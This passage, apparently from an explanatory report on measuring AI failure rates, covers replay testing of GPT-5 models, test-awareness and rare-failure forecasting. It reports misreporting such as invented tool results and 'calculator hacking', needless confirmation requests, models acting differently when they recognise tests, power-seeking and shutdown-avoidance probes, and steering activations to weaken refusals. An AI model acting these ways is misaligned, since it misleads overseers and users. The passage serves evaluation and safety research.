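Bishop and Bloomfield then compared the bound with failure records. In an experiment with three versions of the same program, which contained 31 distinct faults between them, most times between failures were longer than the minimum the bound predicted. In telephone switching equipment, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum. That average was much lower at some later points, apparently because engineers were installing switches at new sites where people used them differently.

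These comparisons are only moderately strong evidence because the researchers based N on the faults people had already found, adding 50% for the telephone equipment. Someone forecasting the failure rate of a new product would have to estimate N beforehand, and an estimate ten times too low would make the bound ten times too low.

The assumption about detection matters a lot for AI products. If a fault causes d failures on average before anyone corrects it, the bound becomes d times as large. A grader that catches only a fifth of failures has the same effect as d = 5, which would raise the earlier bound from 368,000 failures a day to 1.8 million.

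A similar formula applies after release, when users' queries take the place of tests. If a share s of failures leads to a repair, then after t days of use:

expected remaining failures a day ≤ about N ÷ (e × s × t)

The estimate of remaining failures a day does not depend on the number of queries a day, because failures appear sooner in a busier product but the undiscovered ones also recur more often. With 1,000 regions, and one failure in every 1,000 leading to a repair, a month of use could leave about 12,000 failures a day.

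### What new discoveries reveal about the rest

Testers almost never know N, but they can estimate the remaining failure rate without it. The Good-Turing estimate works for failure regions as well as for queries:

remaining failure rate ≈ regions seen exactly once ÷ n

In the worst case described earlier, the million tests would produce about 1,000 failures from 632 regions, and about 368 of those regions would appear exactly once. Dividing 368 by a million gives 0.037%, which matches the true remaining rate.

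This works only if the tester finishes the test before developers repair anything, because a repaired region can't appear a second time. If developers make repairs during the test, the tester can instead look at how often new regions have appeared recently. In the same example, the last 100,000 queries would reveal about 39 new regions, a rate of 0.039%.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) developed this approach for software testing, by analogy with how ecologists estimate the number of species they have yet to find. Böhme fuzzed libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images, and treated each path an input took through the code as a species.

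After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

The time since the last discovery would have been a poor guide. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found nothing new for 18 minutes, although the estimate implied a new path about every minute and a half. At 24 hours it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier, but the estimate implied only one about every 15 minutes.

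The fuzzer ran for a week and tried 973 million inputs without crashing the program. A new kind of crash would count as a new path, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out, this gives a tester a limit even when the test has exposed no errors. The limit is loose, though. If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given a limit of about 1 in 42 million after the first day, far below the path-based limit of 0.8 in a million. A fuzzer's inputs aren't independent, because it builds new ones from those that worked well before. But in trials that took 8.2 months of computing time on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates became less biased as testing went on.

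Later research keeps the two quantities separate. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme define residual risk as the probability that the next test finds a new bug, and discovery probability as the probability that it finds anything new. In the approach they describe, a tester stops once the estimated discovery probability falls below a chosen threshold.

This threshold would be little use for a chatbot if every new query counted as a discovery. In the earlier sample of a million queries, about 35% of future traffic was unseen, so the limit on new failures would be 35%. A tester would do better to count only new kinds of failure. The result also applies only to queries like those in the test. If an AI model writes the test queries, the estimate describes failures on that model's queries, not on real users' queries.

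### Whether language models have faults that can be counted

The calculations so far assume that a product has N separate faults. In ordinary software, a fault is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, and an engineer can correct it. A language model's failures may not divide into separate faults in this way.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public safety test set, on two small models. They collected five responses to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate run.

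| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

The failure rate barely changed, but the number of prompts that had failed doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. If each failing prompt counts as a fault, the number of faults depends on how long the tester keeps looking. Some of the extra failures may be grading errors, since one of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand and disagreed with about a fifth of the automated grader's unsafe verdicts. Still, the general pattern is what one would expect if many prompts fail only occasionally.

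Bishop and Bloomfield considered the extreme case of a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults, in which correcting the faults that appear leaves the failure rate unchanged. A chatbot that gives a false answer once in 10,000 tries on every query would behave similarly if developers corrected one query at a time. To lower its failure rate, they would have to change something that affects all the queries.

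The same experiment also gives some support to the idea of failure regions. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a statistical model on the first five responses and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen, 40.8% of the riskiest tenth of these prompts failed in the longer run, compared with 16.0% of all of them. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had failed worked nearly as well. Failures therefore seem to cluster among similar prompts, although the clusters may have no clear edges. A tester who finds one failure should try similar queries before estimating how much traffic the problem affects.

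### How far a repair reaches

A repair to a language model can be much narrower or much broader than the failure that prompted it. If developers train a model to refuse one wording of a request for a poison recipe, it may still answer other wordings. But when Google limited the use of satire in AI Overviews, it may have prevented thousands of bad answers that nobody had seen.

Broad repairs can reduce the remaining rate below the bound, because they also fix regions the test missed. If the 632 repairs in the worst case also fixed half of the 368 undiscovered regions, 184,000 failures a day would remain instead of 368,000.

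Developers can check how broad a repair is by holding back some examples. They could write 200 versions of a failing question, use half to make the repair and test the product on the other half. If the repaired product answers all 100 held-back versions correctly, the rule of three suggests that it still fails on at most 3% of similar versions. Developers can't infer much from this result about the kinds of versions they didn't think to write.

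Repairs can also cause new failures. Suppose a repair removes a region covering one in a million queries, but has a 1% chance of creating a new region covering 1 in 10,000. On average, it adds as many failures as it removes. In the worst case above, 632 such repairs would on average leave the product failing about a million times a day, as it did before testing. The smaller the region a repair removes, the more easily the repair can add more failures than it removes.

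There is evidence from ordinary software that fixing one fault can introduce another. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most failures to attempts to fix earlier ones. They may have overstated his finding, since they were arguing for a programming method that avoids this kind of debugging. Bishop and Bloomfield compared a predicted minimum time between failures with the times for three versions of a program. Only one time was far below the minimum, and a faulty repair caused it. The repair had little effect on reliability in the long run because testing continued and engineers could find the new fault too.

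A repair made just before release gets no such testing. Littlewood warns that the latest repair might have done any amount of damage, and that earlier test results provide no information about it. For safety-critical systems, he recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free tests since the last repair. If a developer makes its last repair after 900,000 of a million tests and the remaining 100,000 are clean, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000, or up to 30,000 failures a day at a billion daily queries.

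That limit is also less reliable when developers repair and retest until they get a clean result. A version whose failure rate equals the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If developers test ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### What carries over to a retrained model

Training a language model to fix a failure changes numbers throughout the model, so it can alter answers to unrelated queries, whereas correcting a line of code leaves the rest of the program as it was.

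The estimate depends heavily on how much of the earlier testing still counts. Suppose a company tests ten successive versions of a model with a million queries each and repairs every failure it finds. If all the repairs carry over and cause no new failures, the company has in effect run 10 million tests, and 1,000 regions would leave at most about 37,000 failures a day. If each version instead starts afresh with 1,000 regions, the limit stays at 368,000 a day.

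The forecasts that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4 suggest that old results are useful for roughly estimating the rates of common failures, even though many of those rates change. Old results are much weaker evidence that a particular rare failure hasn't come back. Developers can check this directly by rerunning the queries that exposed the failure, several times each in case it appears only occasionally.

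Repairs outside the model are more likely to last. If engineers write a rule that stops AI Overviews from appearing for certain queries, the rule will still work after Google replaces the model. But the model's answers to those queries may be as bad as before, and users will see them if somebody removes the rule.

When people use a model in new ways, evidence from testing may have to be gathered again even if the model stays the same. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that earlier testing provides no evidence about the faults people may encounter when they begin to use a program in a new way. Brady and colleagues found that when one team finished testing a program and passed it to another tester, a number of important bugs often turned up quite quickly. They suggest having different testers work at the same time instead of one after another, because each will then find faults more often.

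## Replaying past conversations through a new model

When a company replaces a model, it already has a record of what people asked the old one. It can run a sample of those queries through the new model before release and count the failures. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues, who tested it there, work like this:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent production conversations, after removing information that could identify anyone.
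2. Keep each message and the conversation before it, and discard everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Search these responses for new kinds of failure, and add any that turn up to the list of known kinds.
5. Fix the grader's instructions and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
6. After release, grade real responses in the same way and compare the rates with the forecasts.

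Suppose someone asked the old model for help with a tax form, got an answer, and then asked which box to use for rental income. The replay keeps both of the user's messages and the old model's first answer, and the new model answers the question about rental income.

The queries are a random sample of traffic, so nobody has to guess what users will ask. Each replay covers only one response. In early experiments, simulating several turns of conversation did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

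### The test on four GPT-5 models

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involved deception, such as inventing the result of a web search or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replayed responses and the real ones. If it missed half the failures in each set, a forecast could match the observed rate even though both figures were too low.

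The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all use by OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, companies using OpenAI's API, and users of the coding agent Codex. People may well keep their most sensitive questions for Temporary Chats. Failures that occur only when the model reads an attached document could not appear in the sample.

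The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

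### How accurate the forecasts were

The replays were good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. For disallowed content, they were correct in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, but 13 cases is a small sample.

Three of the six misses for the Challenging Prompts were ties, because the prompts never produced extremist content from any of the models and so couldn't indicate a change in either direction. Leaving extremism out, the replays were right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven of ten. The replays still did better, but by a narrower margin and on very few cases.

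The predicted rates were usually fairly close to the observed rates. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of failure are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that puts them in roughly the right order will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that failure rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

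A forecast of no change was hard to beat. This table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
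| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay came closer than the old rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how probable each forecast made the observed count, so large misses on common failures affect it most. The replay's miss on fabricated facts was large enough to make its average worse than the old rate's. The team had at first mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, and with the wrong number the replay had the better average. Because one typing error could reverse the result, the comparison is too close to show that either method is better overall.

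The replay did better on larger changes, which matter more. It was closer than the old rates on eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the nine that changed less. The old rates are a good guess when a new model behaves like its predecessor, but a developer can't use them to find out whether it does.

The replay also estimated the rates of six of nine kinds of disallowed content better than the Challenging Prompts did. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers don't treat it as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. With the original forecasts from 6 March, the difference was not significant.

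### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is when the model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

The researchers found that a search of replayed responses would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging because the old conversations didn't have to contain the behaviour; it appeared when the new model answered ordinary questions. But this is a single case, which the researchers checked afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common.

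The worst forecast was for the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over a billion responses, that is 352,000 cases instead of 17,000. The replay also predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer than in GPT-5.2, but it became about three times as common.

### Where the errors come from

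A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people's queries have changed since the sample. After release, the researchers could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4:

- The same model answers the same kind of traffic in the replay and in production, so any difference between those rates comes from the simulated environment.
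- The difference between replaying GPT-5.2's traffic and replaying GPT-5.4's traffic comes from the change in queries.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the true rate is 40 in 100,000. The simulated environment halves it to 20, but the older traffic contains more risky queries, which raises it to 30. The forecast is then a quarter too low, although either error alone would have put it off by half.

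For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was using different software from the live product to generate responses, and they have since corrected this.

This is better than the reverse, because engineers can make a simulation more faithful but can't control what people ask. The result doesn't show that changes in traffic are generally small, though, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released only months apart.

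For the typical kind of failure, the rate also varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may be due to updates OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions. The researchers had sampled from a long period to get a wide range of queries, but they now think the most recent conversations may give better forecasts.

A developer can measure the environment error before release by replaying the old model's traffic through the old model itself, whose real failure rates the developer already knows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, reports this test for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

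To forecast changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, OpenAI compared its simulation of the model with a simulation of another model instead of with production data. If the simulated environment distorts both models' failure rates equally, the distortion cancels. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and saw no calculator hacking. It reported four changes as significant, but one or two could be due to chance because it accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm for each kind of failure and didn't correct for testing many kinds.

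Changes to the simulation make past forecasts hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included forecasts that the company called experimental and sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI suspected, for example, that removing identifying details from conversations caused false alarms about fabricated facts. By July, it had changed the method so much that it could no longer fairly compare those forecasts with what happened.

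### Replaying work that uses tools

Faithful simulation is hardest when the model acts on something outside the conversation. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. The files have usually changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

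Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The second model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. A perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time. The model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them.

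### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it does with real users. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

Recognizing tests can greatly lower a model's measured failure rate. Suppose a model falsely claims to have finished a task in 1% of responses when it doesn't think it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognizes 99% of tests, the measured rate will be 0.01%, a hundred times too low. If it takes 5% of replayed conversations for tests, the measured rate will be 0.95%, which is close to the true rate.

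Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It also labelled between 98.9% and 100% of ordinary tests as tests, including public mathematics and programming problems and tests for deception. These were usually recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

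A model can spot a test more easily when asked to look for one than while answering, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test. They found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses in two groups of alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

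Newer models may detect replays more often, at least in coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI considers the comparison with the original work less informative than its realism test, because several different models did that work. In the realism test, a judge mistook the replay for the real task 42.6% of the time.

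In the same replay, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 seriously misaligned actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flagged actions than Sol. This suggests that awareness of being tested doesn't explain the improvement, although a model may have been aware without saying so. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this awareness in at least 41% of Astra's responses in its own tests. Partly for that reason, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

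### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

Outside auditors can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. People volunteered their conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of them through each of three newer models.

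On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use such forecasts to tell common failures from rare ones, but should not rely on them to choose between two similar models.

Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and the grader used it to detect some kinds of deception. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. But *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that the error roughly tripled for one category, concealed uncertainty, which is hard to judge without knowing whether the model had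 any doubts.

They also found much larger errors for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agents and tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Such a sample can't contain much of the long, tool-heavy work people now give AI models.

Because WildChat is public, auditors can use it to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of its queries through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. Eleven of the models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll warn that GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out favouritism because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

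### How rare a failure a replay can find

Williams and colleagues say a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The expected number of failures is 0.1, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 10%. The table gives the chance for other rates.

| Failure rate | Failures a day, at 1 billion queries | Chance of appearing in 100,000 replays | Chance of appearing in 1 million replays |
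|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5,000 | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |

OpenAI says the practical limit of its experiments is a failure rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages. A million replays would contain only about five failures at that rate, too few to measure it precisely. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million replays, unless it oversampled risky queries and corrected for the oversampling.

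Appearing in the sample is also not enough, because somebody has to notice the failure. For kinds of failure that nobody was looking for, the team set a detection threshold in advance. It applied to the search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after release, and the team calculated it like this:

1. Assume that the search will always notice a new kind of failure that appears at least ten times.
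2. Assume that there are no more than ten new kinds, and allow a 5% chance of missing any of them. That leaves 0.5% for each.
3. A failure has to appear 20 times on average for the chance of seeing fewer than ten to be as low as 0.5%.
4. Divide 20 by 700,000, which gives 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000.

The search found no new kinds of failure. If the assumptions hold, any new kind of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4 was probably rarer than 1 in 35,000. At a billion queries a day, a behaviour just under that rate would still occur about 28,000 times a day.

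The assumption that ten examples are always enough is the weak point, because it rests mainly on the retrospective detection of calculator hacking. If the search needed 100 examples to detect a pattern, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 5,500.

### New features and new users

A replay can only include queries that people have already sent. Before launching AI Overviews in 2024, Google could have run a million past searches through it. That might have exposed some errors about ordinary subjects, but it probably would have missed the bad answer about how many rocks to eat, because hardly anyone had asked that question before.

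The problem is worse when a product gains a new ability. If a chatbot is newly able to send emails, its old conversations will contain few or no requests to send one, so replaying 100 million of them would reveal very little about how often it writes to the wrong person. Williams and colleagues caution that their good results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) likewise argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

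People also adapt to a new model. Someone who finds that it gives better medical answers may start asking about symptoms they would once have taken to a doctor. In a replay, the old model wrote the earlier responses, and the user was reacting to those. If the new model flatters people a little more in every message, a single replayed response won't show how the conversation would have changed after 50 messages.

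New kinds of user can change the failure rate even if existing users carry on as before. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 responses to its present users. The company then launches a version for schools, and pupils soon make up 5% of traffic. If the model gives them dangerous advice once in 1,000 responses, the overall rate becomes:

0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 = about 6 in 100,000

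At a billion queries a day, the company would have forecast 10,000 dangerous answers from the replay, but the true number would be nearly 60,000. It could correct the forecast if it knew what share of the traffic would come from pupils and had a sample of their queries, but it has neither before the launch.

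## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

A replay of a million conversations will probably not include a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Several research groups have tried to estimate rates this low from far fewer responses. They measure how close each query comes to causing a failure, rather than only counting failures.

The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If one query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 50 and another has 1 in 50 million, both will probably get a safe answer if each is tested once. In 10,000 responses to each, the unwanted behaviour would appear about 200 times for the first query and almost certainly not at all for the second.

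A product's failure rate per response is the average elicitation probability across its traffic. Suppose one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and the others never fail. The failure rate is then 1 in a million, or 1,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. A sample of 10,000 random queries would contain about ten of the risky ones, and a tester who ran those ten 1,000 times each would see about ten failures. But the tester doesn't know which ten they are, and running all 10,000 queries 1,000 times each takes 10 million responses, about as many as it would take to see ten failures in random traffic.

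### Harmful answers that appear after thousands of tries

Many queries that look safe in one response have a small chance of failing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests from a public test set. The requests used no tricks to get round the refusals. For each request, the researchers collected one response in which the model always chose the most likely next word, then 10,000 responses with the usual random variation. A grading model classified each response as harmful or not.

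| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking depended on the number of responses per request. With few responses, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 responses per request, it gave them to more.

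The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced a harmful response at least once in 10,000 tries, not the share of responses that were harmful. If each of those 232 or so requests had failed exactly once, only about 1 in 13,500 of the 3.13 million responses would have been harmful. The true share is higher because some requests failed often, but it still wouldn't describe ordinary traffic. Unlike most people's queries, all 313 requests asked for help with something harmful, such as writing a deceptive email to obtain someone's banking details.

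Grading errors may also have raised the figure. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, then 63% of requests will have at least one flagged response after 10,000 tries, even if the model never fails. The low result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this grader's false-alarm rate was not that high for every model, since a constant rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced flagged responses for more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. But false alarms depend on what a model writes, so they could still have been more common for the other models.

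Small changes in wording greatly changed how often the model answered harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer one request, about spreading prejudice, harmfully about once in 8 million tries. For one rewording of that request, the estimate was 28%. They also tested 100 requests directly, with 100 responses each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. An elicitation probability therefore applies to only one wording, and a tester who measures it for a single wording may learn little about how the model handles the same request when other people word it differently.

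### Forecasting the worst query from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred queries to predict the highest one among many thousands. Most of the authors worked at Anthropic. Their method looks only at the riskiest queries in the sample and asks how quickly the risk rises from one to the next:

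1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Give each query a score of −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the queries by score. The share of queries that score at least as high as the one ranked k is about k/m. Statisticians call this share the survival probability, S.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: log S = a × score + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach the higher scores.
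5. Among n queries, the worst should have a score close to Q, the score that only 1 query in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n gives log(1/n) = aQ + b.
6. Solve for Q and turn it back into a probability.

So:

Q = −(log n + b) ÷ a

highest elicitation probability ≈ e^(−e^(−Q))

The paper prints the first formula with a minus sign before b, which is a slip.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, these values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the line becomes straight far enough into the tail. They had reasons to expect this pattern but no proof, so the main evidence for it is the accuracy of the forecasts.

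As an invented example, suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest 1 in 100,000, and the ten scores lie exactly on a line. With natural logarithms, the two scores are −2.220 and −2.443, and the logarithms of their survival probabilities are −6.908 and −4.605. The line through them has a = −10.32 and b = −29.82. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so:

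Q = −(11.51 − 29.82) ÷ (−10.32) = −1.774

This corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 1 in 360. With the misprinted sign, the answer would have been 98%.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 360 |
| 1 million | 1 in 110 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 11 |

The forecast is sensitive to the few queries it is based on. If the top of the line were at 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 106. At 1 in 20,000, it would be about 1 in 1,500.

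A failure can be likely even when no single query is likely to cause one. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 50,000, the chance of at least one failure is 86%. Jones and colleagues therefore also used their line to forecast the chance of at least one failure and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level.

### How well the forecasts worked

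Most of the tests concerned misuse. The researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, then measured how likely Claude models were to reveal a particular piece of information. They usually calculated the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence or keyword, because this can be computed from the model's output probabilities without sampling. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared those forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

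The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, to all the test queries instead of only the top ten.

| Quantity forecast in the misuse tests | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal fit |
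|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | a factor of about 50 | a factor of about 240 |
| Share of queries above a chosen level | a factor of about 6 | a factor of about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | a factor of about 20 | a factor of about 330 |

Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was a factor of 50 because the remaining forecasts were very bad. Even if every forecast in the 72% had been off by the full factor of ten, the other 28% would have to be off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Errors this large were possible because many of the probabilities of exact sentences were tiny.

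The straight-line fit underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. This is an advantage because an underestimate may lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. However, the straight-line fit overestimates more often than it underestimates. In a separate test on choosing between two red-teaming models, the overestimate grew as the forecasts extended further ahead.

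Fixed sentences are a crude measure of harm, because a model can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers collected at least 100 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each query and checked whether each response contained the relevant keyword. Estimates for the worst query were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. However, the keywords were common enough to appear within a few hundred responses, so the test doesn't show that the method is equally accurate for much rarer failures.

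In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as ones for a medical or sales assistant. The forecasts in this experiment were even more accurate, but a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

All of these tests used queries from the same source to make and check the forecast. The forecasts extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, from about 100 queries to about 100,000.

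### Importance sampling

The forecast requires an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a low probability by repeated sampling takes many responses. To estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%, a tester needs to see about 100 failures, which takes about 10 million responses to a single query.

Importance sampling makes the failures more common and then corrects for having done so. The tester alters the model so that it fails more often, collects responses from the altered model, and weights each one by how much likelier the original model was to write it:

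estimated elicitation probability = (1/k) × sum over the failing responses of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model)

Here k is the total number of responses, including the ones that don't fail.

Suppose the original model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 100,000 responses, and the altered model gives it once in ten. Each appearance gets a weight of 0.00001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.0001. In 1,000 responses from the altered model, the answer should appear about 100 times. The estimated rate for the original model is then 100 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The tester would need about 10 million responses from the original model to reach the same precision.

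Real savings are much smaller, because nobody knows how to alter a model so precisely. Angell and colleagues altered a model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it generates text. They compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests and partly removed the difference, which weakened the model's tendency to refuse. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could blend the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few words. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

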